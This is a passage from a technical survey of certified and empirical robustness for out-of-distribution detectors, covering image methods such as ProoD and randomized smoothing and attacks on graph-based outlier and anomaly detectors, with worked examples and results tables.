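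GOOD's main weakness is that interval bounds work only for fairly shallow networks. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 90%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 95%. When its developers later trained it on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this loss of accuracy by using two networks. One is an ordinary classifier, which gives the probability p(y|x, in) of class y on the assumption that x is in-distribution. The other is a small *discriminator*, which estimates the probability p(in|x) that the assumption is true. ProoD combines them as

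$$p(y|x)=p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}|x)+\frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}|x)\big)$$

where K is the number of classes. If the discriminator is certain that x is an outlier, every class gets 1/K. The detection score is the largest p(y|x).

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, so replacing it with 1 gives a bound that depends only on the discriminator:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(y|z+\delta)\;\le\;\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(\text{in}|z+\delta)+\frac{1}{K}$$

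If interval bounds show that the discriminator's output stays below 0.2 in a ten-class problem, the confidence stays below 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if an attacker completely controls the classifier. The classifier can therefore have any architecture.

The discriminator is a five-layer network with output g(x), which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) turns into a probability. Its training loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ⁽ˣ⁾) for an in-distribution image x and log(1 + e^ḡ⁽ᶻ⁾) for an outlier z, where ḡ(z) is the upper interval bound on g. This loss requires one bound per outlier, whereas GOOD requires one for each pair of classes. Meinke and colleagues found the training much more stable. They then kept the discriminator fixed and trained the classifier on the combined output.

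They also added a constant Δ to g before training the classifier, to make the discriminator less likely to classify inputs as outliers. The discriminator had been trained as if half of all inputs were outliers and an attacker had altered every outlier. A larger Δ improves detection on clean data but weakens the guarantee. They chose 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100.

The table compares ProoD with a GOOD model retrained on the same example outliers, with bounds on 80% of them. Both methods use CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a training budget of 0.01.

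| Outliers | GOOD, clean | GOOD, guaranteed at 0.01 | GOOD, guaranteed at 8/255 | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed at 0.01 | ProoD, guaranteed at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.471 | 0.375 | 0.898 | 0.461 | 0.392 |
| House numbers | 0.908 | 0.434 | 0.386 | 0.983 | 0.533 | 0.469 |
| Classrooms | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.502 |
| Smooth noise | 0.962 | 0.729 | 0.611 | 0.999 | 0.382 | 0.304 |

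ProoD detects clean outliers better in every row and classifies 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 87.4% for this GOOD model. Neither has consistently better guarantees. Both still perform fairly well at 8/255, three times the perturbation budget they were trained for.

These guarantees are still modest. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack, and ProoD's guarantee for CIFAR-100 images is below that. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, the guarantees at 0.01 range from 0.090 to 0.225. ProoD did better on full-resolution photographs, where a model trained on nine groups of animals from ImageNet had guaranteed AUROCs of 0.575 for flowers, 0.657 for cars and 0.674 for aircraft.

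Tighter bounds would hardly raise the guarantees, because attacks already lower the AUROC almost to the guaranteed values. For the outliers in the table, the AUROC under attack at 0.01 was at most 0.014 above the guaranteed one, except for uniform noise, where it was 0.947 and the guarantee was 0.350. Meinke and colleagues also trained ten discriminators of different sizes and found no relation between size and guarantee. The limit seems to be how well a discriminator can separate outliers from in-distribution images when an attacker may alter the outliers. Even on clean CIFAR-100 images, ProoD's discriminator alone has an AUROC of only 0.629.

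ProoD also fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data, because all weights in its discriminator's last layer are negative. As an image x is scaled up to αx, the last hidden layer's outputs can't be negative, and at least one of them normally grows in proportion to α. The negative weights therefore make g(αx) tend to minus infinity, so p(in|αx) tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1/K. The proof fails in any direction where all those outputs stop growing, but the researchers searched for such directions and found none.

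### Almost no certificates at the usual threshold

The guarantees look much worse at a single threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD certified about one of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 0.01, and none of the house numbers, classrooms or smooth noise. Tighter bounds would hardly help, since the attack got 997 of the 1,000 CIFAR-100 images past the detector.

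The way ProoD combines its networks makes this likely. Most CIFAR-10 images have a confidence near 1, which is higher than many of the outliers' upper bounds, so the guaranteed AUROC stays well above zero. The threshold, however, depends on the 5% of images with the lowest confidence. If it is 0.7, an outlier is certified only if 0.9p + 0.1 is below 0.7, where p is the upper bound on p(in|z). This requires p to be below 0.67. Since Δ = 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, the bound must have been below 0.09 before the shift.

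The discriminator alone certified 12.5% of the CIFAR-100 images and 15.1% of the house numbers at its own 95% threshold. The guarantee holds for those images, but even without an attack the discriminator missed 83.9% of the CIFAR-100 images and 76.9% of the house numbers. Someone who needs certified rejections could use a higher threshold and accept more false alarms.

Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method can give useful guarantees on missed outliers at this threshold. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) later reported a slightly better figure for the original GOOD model, which certified about 28% of outliers on average. However, two of the eight outlier sets were pure noise, and certifying every image in those two alone would give an average of 25%.

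### The median-smoothing bound

GOOD and ProoD need special training, but *randomized smoothing* can certify an existing detector by scoring many noisy copies of each input. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved a bound for the median of such scores. They developed it for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in an image, but it holds for any number computed from an image.

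Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value of z. Let M(z) be the median score of the noisy copies, and Q_p(z) the score that a share p of them doesn't exceed. The budget here limits the *length* d of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Then

$$Q_{\Phi(-d/s)}(z)\;\le\;M(z+\delta)\;\le\;Q_{\Phi(d/s)}(z)\qquad\text{whenever }\|\delta\|_2\le d$$

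where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For d = s, the two limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles of the scores around the original image.

To see why, take d = s and let c be the 84th-percentile score around z.

1. By definition, 84% of the noisy copies of z fall in the region of images that score at most c.
2. The attacker moves the centre of the noise by s, so that some copies leave this region. The region that loses the most copies is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, according to a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
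3. Such a boundary must lie exactly s away from z, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above its mean.
4. After the move, the centre sits on the boundary, and half of the copies still score at most c.
5. Any other region keeps at least half of them, so the new median can't exceed c.

For other lengths, Φ(d/s) replaces 84%, and the same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

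An outlier therefore has a certificate against changes of length s if its 84th-percentile score is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8.3 and an outlier's noisy copies have a median score of 7.0, an 84th percentile of 7.9 and a 97.7th percentile of 8.6. The detector provably flags the outlier after any change of length s, because 7.9 is below the threshold, but the bound gives no certificate for length 2s, because 8.6 is above it. The lower limit protects in-distribution inputs from false alarms in the same way. GOOD and ProoD aren't designed to provide this second guarantee.

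The bound for the average score depends on the lowest and highest possible scores. An energy score has no minimum or maximum, so that bound is vacuous, but the bound for the median still works. The median bound can't be tightened without using some property of the network, because a linear score reaches it exactly.

In practice the percentile has to be estimated. The highest of n sampled scores is at least as high as the percentile p with probability 1 − pⁿ or more, so it is a cautious estimate if n is large enough. The table applies this to a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with noise of 0.1, the setting that Stoica and colleagues use for ROSS. The figures are calculated here from the bound. Stoica and colleagues don't report them, and describe ROSS's resistance to attacks as empirical.

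| Length of the change | Same change to every pixel value | Percentile needed | Copies for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46/255 | 84.1 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.92/255 | 97.7 | 301 |
| 0.3 | 1.38/255 | 99.87 | 5,114 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | practically 100 | impossible |

If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, the change has length √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, more than 17 times the noise. The bound then needs a percentile that excludes only about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ of the copies. That percentile can't be estimated from any sample, so the bound certifies nothing at 8/255, the budget most attacks on detectors use. Raising the noise to 1.74 would bring the percentile back to the 84th, but it would obscure the image, because pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore can't rule out a successful attack on ROSS at 8/255, though this doesn't show that one exists.

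The certificates can be weak even at lengths where the bound applies. Chiang and colleagues used noise of 0.25, changes of length up to 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. Smoothing reduced the average precision of the object detector YOLOv3, a measure of how many of its boxes are right, from 48.7% to about 32%. The certified average precision was 4.2%. An attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so they conclude that the bound is probably quite loose. But the attack was weak, with 20 steps and five noisy copies for each gradient, so the true robustness could be well below what this result suggests.

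### DISTRO

Franco and colleagues combined the two approaches in DISTRO. It keeps ProoD's discriminator and puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to each image, and the denoiser removes it in a single step, which should also remove much of an attacker's perturbation.

The guarantee against changes to each pixel value comes from the discriminator, so it is the same as ProoD's. For changes of up to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUROC averaged over eight outlier sets was 0.595 for DISTRO and 0.596 for ProoD. Under attack, DISTRO scored much higher, at 0.832 against 0.642. The difference shrank to 0.717 against 0.646 when the researchers retrained both with the same architecture and example outliers. Part of the difference may also come from the attack, because the researchers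 took its settings from the ProoD tests. ProoD involves no randomness, and the paper notes that random noise makes standard attacks less effective.

The paper also reports a second guaranteed AUROC, for changes of limited length, where DISTRO scores 0.890 and ProoD 0.524. It comes from a new theorem about smoothed confidence. Let p be the average confidence in the top class over the noisy copies. If p is above 1/2, then for every change shorter than sΦ⁻¹(p), the confidence stays below

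$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The theorem is correct, but the AUROC based on it isn't a lower limit on the worst case, for several reasons.

- Outliers with p of 1/2 or less have no bound under the theorem, yet they receive a score of 0, the best possible result for the detector.
- When p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 1, which no confidence can do anyway.
- The length covered depends on p and can be tiny. At p = 0.51 and noise of 0.12, it is 0.003.
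- In-distribution images also receive the upper bound, although an attacker would lower their scores.

A high guaranteed AUROC can be misleading. ATOM had the highest in the table for changes of limited length, 0.972, but under noise it assigned CIFAR-10 images to its outlier class, so its certified classification accuracy was 0%.

A sound version needs only a fixed length d and a bound that holds for every p. Chiang and colleagues quote one from earlier work, which for a confidence between 0 and 1 becomes

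$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

If an outlier has an average confidence of 0.1, that average provably stays below 0.22 after any change of length s/2. The guaranteed AUROC would use this upper bound for outliers and either the clean score or the matching lower bound for in-distribution images.

### Lipschitz networks and recent work

Another way to get a certificate is to build a network whose output can't change much when the input changes slightly. A score is *1-Lipschitz* if a change of length d to the input never moves the score by more than d. An outlier then has a certificate against changes of length d whenever its score is more than d below the threshold. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, points out that they give this guarantee in a single run, with no sampling and no separate certification method.

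*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) applies this to detectors that learn from normal data only. The guaranteed AUROC can be calculated from the clean scores. If an attacker can move every input by d, an in-distribution input that scores more than 2d above an outlier is guaranteed to still score higher after the attack. If the ten-input example from the first section came from a 1-Lipschitz score, its AUROC of 0.96 would become a guaranteed 0.88 at d = 0.5, because the in-distribution input scores more than 1 higher in 22 of the 25 pairs. This guarantee allows for attacks on both in-distribution inputs and outliers, unlike those of GOOD and ProoD. However, it is difficult to train a 1-Lipschitz score that separates images widely enough. On a CIFAR image, a change of 8/255 to every pixel value again has a length of 1.74, so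 the two scores in each pair would have to be more than 3.48 apart.

No certificate from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on ProoD's for outliers on these image datasets. The closest recent work, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), instead gives conditions under which a detector provably rejects attacked versions of in-distribution images. For networks without a known Lipschitz constant, the condition involves the clean original of the attacked image, which an evaluator has but a deployed detector doesn't.

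### Proven and tested robustness

The table compares ProoD's proven guarantees with the test results of AROS, the strongest of the adversarially trained detectors. Each of the two CIFAR datasets supplies the outliers for the other.

| Detector | Evidence | Budget | Inputs altered | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | Proof | 0.01 | Outliers | 0.461 | 0.173 |
| ProoD | Proof | 8/255 | Outliers | 0.392 | 0.137 |
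| ProoD | Attack | 8/255 | Outliers | 0.410 | 0.141 |
| AROS | Attack | 8/255 | Both | 0.801 | 0.670 |

Mirzaei and Mathis report results for AROS that are at least twice as high as ProoD's guarantees, even though their attack altered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. A better attack could lower the AROS results, but not ProoD's guarantees. This happened to ATOM, whose developers had reported an AUROC of 0.889 at 8/255 for its CIFAR-10 model. When Meinke and colleagues attacked the published model at only 0.01, the AUROC fell to between 0.086 and 0.400, depending on the outliers.

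Adversarial training may provide much robustness that interval bounds can't prove. Meinke and colleagues also combined their discriminator with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers and a budget of 0.01, the AUROC under attack was 0.756 and the guaranteed AUROC was 0.143. The proof uses only the discriminator and assumes that the attacker can make the classifier fully confident, so the classifier's robustness doesn't raise the guaranteed AUROC. For a low-stakes filter, the AUROC under attack may be the more useful guide. If a single missed outlier could do serious harm, the relevant figure is the share of outliers certified at the deployed threshold, which is close to zero for ProoD.

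## How graph detectors work, and how they are attacked

A graph detector usually scores a node partly from its neighbours, so an attacker can change the score without altering the node itself. An image detector, by contrast, computes a score from the image's own pixels.

### Outlying nodes and outlying graphs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks. *Node-level* detection looks for outlying nodes inside a graph. For example, an online shop might link each transaction to the accounts, devices and payment tokens involved, and flag a transaction unlike those in the training data. Outliers can share edges with in-distribution nodes. *Graph-level* detection scores whole graphs, such as molecules, and flags those that don't resemble the training collection. An outlying graph can consist entirely of familiar nodes joined in an unfamiliar way.

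A graph-level detector condenses many nodes into one result, which can hide a small unfamiliar part. If 29 atoms have a feature value of 1 and one unusual atom has 10, the average is only 1.3. Some detectors therefore compare several descriptions of the same graph. GOOD-D, for example, learns from unlabelled graphs to produce descriptions that agree at the level of single nodes, whole graphs and groups of graphs. It treats disagreement as a sign of an outlier.

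Node-level detectors have the opposite problem. They have to decide how far to trust the neighbours, which may themselves be outliers.

### GNNSafe

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced GNNSafe, which needs only an ordinary GNN classifier. The starting score S⁽⁰⁾ of each node is the same energy score as for images, computed from the GNN's logits for that node. GNNSafe then averages each node's score with those of its neighbours N(v):

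$$S^{(t)}_v=\alpha\,S^{(t-1)}_v+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}S^{(t-1)}_u$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. After a chosen number of steps, GNNSafe accepts the node if its score reaches the threshold. This score propagation has no trained parameters and runs only when the detector is in use. The paper's formulas use the energy, which is the negative of this score.

The idea is that connected nodes tend to come from the same source. An in-distribution node may get a low initial score because the GNN had few labelled examples to learn from, and its neighbours' scores can help correct that. If its own score is 3, its neighbours' scores average 9 and α is 0.5, one step raises its score to 6.

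Wu and colleagues call the detector "provably effective", but their propositions are much weaker than a certificate. One is that training raises the scores of in-distribution nodes overall. A training step applied directly to the logits changes a node's score in proportion to p_y − Σp_k², where p_k is the probability the GNN gives class k and y is the correct class. This difference is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability. But if the GNN gives the correct class 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9, the difference is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72, and the score falls. The proposition also doesn't cover outliers.

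Another proposition is that propagation raises a node's score if its neighbours' average score is higher, and lowers it if their average is lower. This holds for any weighted average, including one over neighbours an attacker has chosen.

### Evidence, bounded scores and medians

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, spread evidence instead of energy. Their model, GPN, first turns each node's own features into a short vector, ignoring the graph. For each class c, it estimates how densely the training data fill the space around that vector, and converts the density into a *pseudo-count* β_c, as if it had seen that many examples of the class. It then averages the pseudo-counts over the graph:

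$$\beta^{\text{agg}}_c(v)=\sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c(u)$$

The weight Π_vu is the personalised PageRank of node u, the share of time that a random walk spends at u if it keeps restarting from v. For each v, the weights add up to 1. GPN adds a prior count, usually 1, for each class, and the total is the detection score. If an outlier has almost no evidence of its own, but a node with 100 pseudo-counts has a weight of 0.3, the outlier receives 30 pseudo-counts from that node.

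Stadler and colleagues designed GPN to satisfy three axioms. One requires the prediction for a node without neighbours to depend only on that node's features. Another requires that, other things being equal, greater certainty about a node should increase certainty about its neighbours. This is sensible if the edges are genuine, but it also means that an outlier can make the model more certain about it by connecting to nodes with high-certainty predictions.

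Later detectors change how the information spreads. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimates, includes two variants of GPN with different propagation rules. On a small synthetic graph, one variant concentrated its uncertainty near the boundaries between clusters, where it made all its mistakes. GPN's uncertainty was more evenly spread and less informative. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* combines energies computed at several structural levels, from single nodes to wider neighbourhoods, and constrains them so that the model behaves sensibly far from the training data.

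*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces NODESAFE, which keeps GNNSafe's propagation but changes the training. The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which the usual classification loss does not constrain, so some nodes can get extreme scores that propagation then spreads to their neighbours. NODESAFE adds penalties that make the logit vectors of different nodes similar in length and sum.

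Yang and colleagues state that if all logit vectors have length M, the score for C classes can't exceed log C + M/√C. That limit is wrong, because with seven classes and M = 10 it is 5.7, while one logit of 10 and six zeros give a score of 10.0. A correct limit is M + log C, or 11.9 here. The scores are still bounded, but more loosely, and only if the lengths are equal. The penalty encourages equal lengths during training but can't enforce them on a node that an attacker has altered.

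*Refining Norms* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) presents RAGNOR, which works on a trained GNN without retraining. It scores a node by the length of its *embedding*, the vector the GNN computes for that node. RAGNOR standardises these lengths across the graph, takes the median over each node's neighbours instead of the mean, and combines the results over several distances. The median is meant to keep a few anomalous neighbours from distorting a node's score.

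### Performance without an attack

The detectors' results look reasonable on standard benchmarks but are close to chance on a recent synthetic one. The table shows the share of outliers that each detector accepts at the usual threshold. The standard figures are averages over three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed), calculated from Yang and colleagues' results. The synthetic figures come from the 2026 revision of the survey by Cai and colleagues and cover graphs whose nodes link to their own class no more often than to other classes.

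| Detector | Structure, standard | Structure, synthetic | Features, standard | Features, synthetic | New class, standard | New class, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.5% | 94.2% | 68.5% | 94.1% | 44.4% | 90.4% |
| Energy | 85.1% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 94.9% | 41.7% | 92.5% |
| GPN | 78.3% | 94.7% | 63.7% | 94.5% | 43.0% | 91.6% |
| GNNSafe | 64.2% | 93.9% | 47.2% | 95.0% | 34.6% | 92.7% |
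| NODESAFE | 35.8% | 94.7% | 29.2% | 94.9% | 27.9% | 93.8% |

The standard benchmark creates outliers by altering the graph's structure, mixing node features or leaving a class out of the training data. The structural changes alter edges to produce nodes that a detector should flag. They are not attacks, because they are not chosen to raise those nodes' scores. Propagation helps on these tests. GNNSafe, which adds propagation to the energy score, misses fewer outliers than the energy score alone in every column of standard results.

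For the synthetic benchmark, Cai and colleagues generated graphs of 1,200 nodes in three classes, with about 12 neighbours per node. They turned a random half of the nodes into outliers. The feature shift rotates two directions in which the features vary, without changing the information the features carry about a node's class. The structural shift rewires edges according to a hidden trait of the nodes, but preserves each node's number of neighbours and the number of edges between each pair of classes.

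Cai and colleagues tested six graph detectors along with the softmax and energy scores. Under the feature shift, the structural shift and both combined, all eight did about as well as random scores. Their mean AUROCs were between 0.489 and 0.515, and they accepted about 94% to 96% of the outliers at a threshold that accepts at least 95% of in-distribution nodes.

These shifts are artificial and deliberately subtle, so the results don't show that the detectors would fail on most real outliers. Cai and colleagues fitted two simple statistical scores to in-distribution data, one based on features and one on agreement between neighbours, and both were also near chance on the structural shift. Placing outliers at random also removes the benefit of propagation, because about half of every node's neighbours are outliers. In a citation network, papers from a left-out class probably cite each other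 much more often than that.

The results for new classes are harder to excuse, because the features contained useful information that the detectors lost or failed to use. The eight detectors had AUROCs between 0.451 and 0.636, whereas the simple feature score reached about 0.80. On graphs whose nodes mostly link to others of the same class, the GNN behind three of the detectors classified 98.4% of in-distribution nodes correctly, but those three detectors had AUROCs of only 0.586 to 0.610.

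An evaluator should check the detector's results on clean data before testing any attack. If the detector already accepts 95% of outliers, an attack can only get the remaining 5% accepted, so a score that hardly changes under attack is not evidence of robustness.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker on a graph has three main options:

- **Edges.** The attacker adds or deletes connections, for example by following or unfollowing accounts.
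- **Features.** The attacker edits the data attached to a node, such as a profile text or the duration of a network connection.
- **Injected nodes.** The attacker creates new nodes, such as fake accounts, and chooses their features and edges. The budget has to limit the edges of each new node as well as the number of nodes, since a single new node could otherwise connect to the whole graph.

Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. In a test-time attack, or *evasion*, the attacker changes it while the detector and its threshold stay fixed. In a training-time attack, or *poisoning*, the attacker changes it before the developer fits the detector to it. The distinction is less clear for graphs than for images, because many node-level detectors train on the same graph as the nodes they will score. An edge added to hide one node may then also change the model's weights or the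 threshold.

Even with fixed weights, one change can affect the scores of many nodes. Two GNN layers carry a change two edges away, and two steps of score propagation extend this to four. If every node has ten neighbours and these neighbourhoods don't overlap, a change to one node's features can reach the scores of 10 + 90 + 810 + 7,290 = 8,200 others. The effect on distant nodes is usually small, but an attacker can influence a target from many nodes. In an image classifier that scores each picture separately, changing one picture doesn't affect the scores of others.

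### Hiding an outlier with six edges

Suppose a detector uses one propagation step, giving a weight of 0.5 to a node's own score and 0.5 to the mean of its neighbours' scores. It flags nodes whose final score is below 4. If an outlier and its two neighbours all score 1, the outlier's final score is 1 and the detector flags it.

The attacker now adds six edges connecting the outlier to nodes that score 9. The mean over its eight neighbours becomes (2 × 1 + 6 × 9)/8 = 7, and its final score becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4. This reaches the threshold, so the detector accepts the outlier. The table shows the score after each edge, and the score if the detector instead used the neighbours' median, as RAGNOR does in one of its steps.

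| New edges | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the mean | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.67 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Score with the median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The median ignores the first new neighbour but fails after three, because the attacker's nodes are then in the majority. The median helps most against extreme scores. If the attacker could find a node that scores 100, one edge would defeat the mean, but defeating the median would still take three. The same reasoning supports limiting extreme scores, as NODESAFE tries to do. Against nodes that score 9, the mean is safer in this example. For an outlier with 20 neighbours that score 1, the attacker needs 60 new edges to defeat the mean and 21 to defeat the median.

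The example holds the outlier's own score fixed at 1. This is realistic for GPN, which computes a node's own evidence from that node's features alone. In GNNSafe, the new edges also change the outlier's logits, because the GNN computes them after mixing in the new neighbours' features. Features from typical in-distribution nodes will often raise the outlier's own score, so fewer than six edges may be enough. They could also lower it, so an evaluator has to rerun the whole detector after each change.

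An attacker can use the same method to cause a false alarm. An in-distribution node whose own score is 5 and whose two neighbours each score 9 has a final score of 7. Adding seven edges to nodes that score 1 lowers the neighbours' mean to 25/9 ≈ 2.8 and the final score to 3.9, so the detector flags the node. On a network where anyone can follow anyone, the victim can't prevent this. A node whose own score is 9 is safe from this attack because its own score contributes 4.5 to the final score.

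### Anomaly detectors as the nearest test

A brief search found no published attack aimed directly at GNNSafe or a similar detector, but researchers have attacked graph anomaly detectors, which are closely related.

Cai and colleagues explain that anomaly detection looks for departures from patterns considered normal for an application, while OOD detection tests whether an input belongs to a specified population. The tasks are the same if that population is the normal data. They differ if, say, a bank expands to a new country. The new customers may behave normally, but a detector meant to flag every new source of data would have to flag them. An anomaly detector may also have no clean training set, and may have to find unusual nodes in the same graph it is trained on.

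### BinarizedAttack

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, attacked OddBall, a detector that uses only the graph's structure. For each node i, OddBall counts its neighbours N_i and the edges E_i among the node and its neighbours. In many networks, E_i grows roughly as a power of N_i, so OddBall fits a straight line to the logarithms and compares E_i with the value Ê_i that the line predicts. Its anomaly score is high for suspicious nodes, the reverse of a detection score:

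$$A_i=\frac{\max(E_i,\hat E_i)}{\min(E_i,\hat E_i)}\,\ln\!\big(|E_i-\hat E_i|+1\big)$$

A node's anomaly score is high if its neighbours have very few edges among them or nearly all the possible ones. If a node has ten neighbours with no edges among them, so that E = 10, and the line predicts 30, its score is 3 × ln 21 ≈ 9.1. If the attacker adds ten edges between the neighbours, the score falls to 1.5 × ln 11 ≈ 3.6, provided the line doesn't move.

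PGD's small steps don't work directly on edges. BinarizedAttack therefore gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly it favours changing that pair. It rounds these numbers to decide which edges to change and evaluates the resulting graph. It then uses the gradient to update the unrounded numbers, with a penalty that keeps the number of changes small. The attack also accounts for OddBall refitting its line to the altered graph.

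Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on two synthetic graphs and three samples of real networks, each with about 1,000 nodes. They chose 10 or 30 targets from the 50 nodes with the highest anomaly scores. It reduced the targets' total anomaly score by up to 90% while changing less than 2% of the edges for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30. The attack took about 4 edge changes per target in a network of Bitcoin traders, 5 in a network of bloggers and 9 in a network of Wikipedia votes. For one Wikipedia user, deleting edges reduced the score from 8.4 to 0.29.

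These budgets are small, but Zhu and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who can tamper with the data on their way to the defender, and so knows the whole graph and can add or delete any edge. A person who controls a single account can't add friendships between other people. The paper also reports how far the anomaly score falls, not what share of targets escape detection at a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how many anomalies the detector would miss.

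The attack partly transferred to detectors it wasn't designed for. Zhu and colleagues trained two detectors based on learned embeddings on the altered graphs. For GAL, which uses a GNN, changing 2% of the edges lowered the targets' predicted probability of being anomalous by about 25%. For ReFeX, which builds its embeddings from counts of neighbours and edges, changing 100 edges in the Wikipedia network lowered that probability by 56%. Fitting OddBall's line with methods that resist outliers reduced the effect of the original attack only slightly.

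Zhu and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to notice, because a statistical test at the 1% level almost never found a change in the distribution of E across the graph. The more common 5% level makes changes easier to detect. At that level, the test would have detected the change in all ten runs on the Bitcoin and Wikipedia networks, but in none of the five on the blog network.

### Attacking detectors that use a GNN

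GNN-based detectors are harder to poison, because the attacker has to predict how each change to the graph will affect the trained weights. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (*From Bi-Level to One-Level*, 2022) avoided repeated training by attacking a simpler substitute, a two-layer GNN without non-linear functions. A formula gives the substitute's weights directly from the graph, so the attacker can compute gradients that account for the effect of each change on those weights. The researchers then trained six other anomaly detectors on the altered graphs. The table shows the AUROC of each on Cora, where the anomalies are 150 nodes that they connected into tight groups.

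| Detector | No change | Up to 1% of edges | 7–10% | 20–25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-reweight | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GAT-reweight | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| FdGars | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| GEM | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Player2vec | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| GraphSMOTE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Changing 1% of the edges, or about 58 of Cora's 5,803, has little effect on most of these detectors. FdGars and Player2vec fall to 0.54 and 0.53 after the attack changes 10% to 15% of the edges, while GCN-reweight and GAT-reweight are still at 0.60 after changes to 15% to 20%. Both budgets are far larger than the attack on OddBall needed, but the attacks had different aims, so this doesn't show that GNNs resist attacks much better than OddBall. The attack on OddBall concentrated a few changes on each target, whereas this one tried to make the detector worse for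 every node. It also optimised its changes against the substitute rather than the six detectors, so a direct attack could do more damage with the same budget.

In the attack on OddBall, 94.7% of the changes to the Bitcoin network were in the targets' immediate neighbourhood. This result is more relevant to an attacker who wants to hide one account. Restricting the attack to that neighbourhood made it twice as fast on a larger network, but less effective.

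### Attacking edges through features

Some detectors build their graph from feature data by joining any two inputs that are similar enough. Lai, Waniek and colleagues (2023), in *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection*, point out that an attacker can then change the edges by changing the features. The detectors in their study use a random walk through the graph to flag nodes that the walk rarely reaches, or whose neighbours are weakly connected to each other.

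Lai and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given budget is enough to hide a set of targets is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works for every graph. This hardness offers little protection in practice, because an attacker doesn't need the best set of changes. The table shows the share of targets that escaped detection after one of Lai and colleagues' two attacks on the edges. The budget is a percentage of the targets' total edges, so at 40% a target with ten edges adds four changes to the budget.

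| Data and share of nodes flagged | No attack | 20% | 40% | 100% | 100%, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and authors, top 10% | 0% | 28% | 36% | 74% | 0% |
| Magazine reviews, top 10% | 38% | 60% | 74% | 86% | 40% |
| Network connections, top 5% | 4.5% | 24.5% | 62% | 87.5% | 8.5% |
| Handwritten digits, top 10% | 0% | 13.5% | 51.5% | 99.5% | 5% |

Changing edges at random barely helps an attacker, just as random noise does little to an image detector. Lai and colleagues took their targets from the 100 most anomalous nodes, but the column without an attack shows that the detector never flagged some of them. With the magazine reviews, the full budget therefore raised the escape rate by 48 percentage points, to 86%. When the detector flagged only the top 5% of nodes in the paper and author data, 56% of the targets escaped without an attack.

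The attack on features does not change the targets' own features, because a malicious network connection may need them to work. The attacker first computes which edges would hide the targets, then alters the features of other nodes until the detector builds a graph with similar edges. The altered data also affected detectors that use no graph. An isolation forest, which separates unusual points by random splits, gave the targets anomaly scores 25% to 48% lower after training on the altered network data. ECOD, which looks for extreme values of each feature, gave them scores only 4% to 6% lower.

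### What a direct attack would have to test

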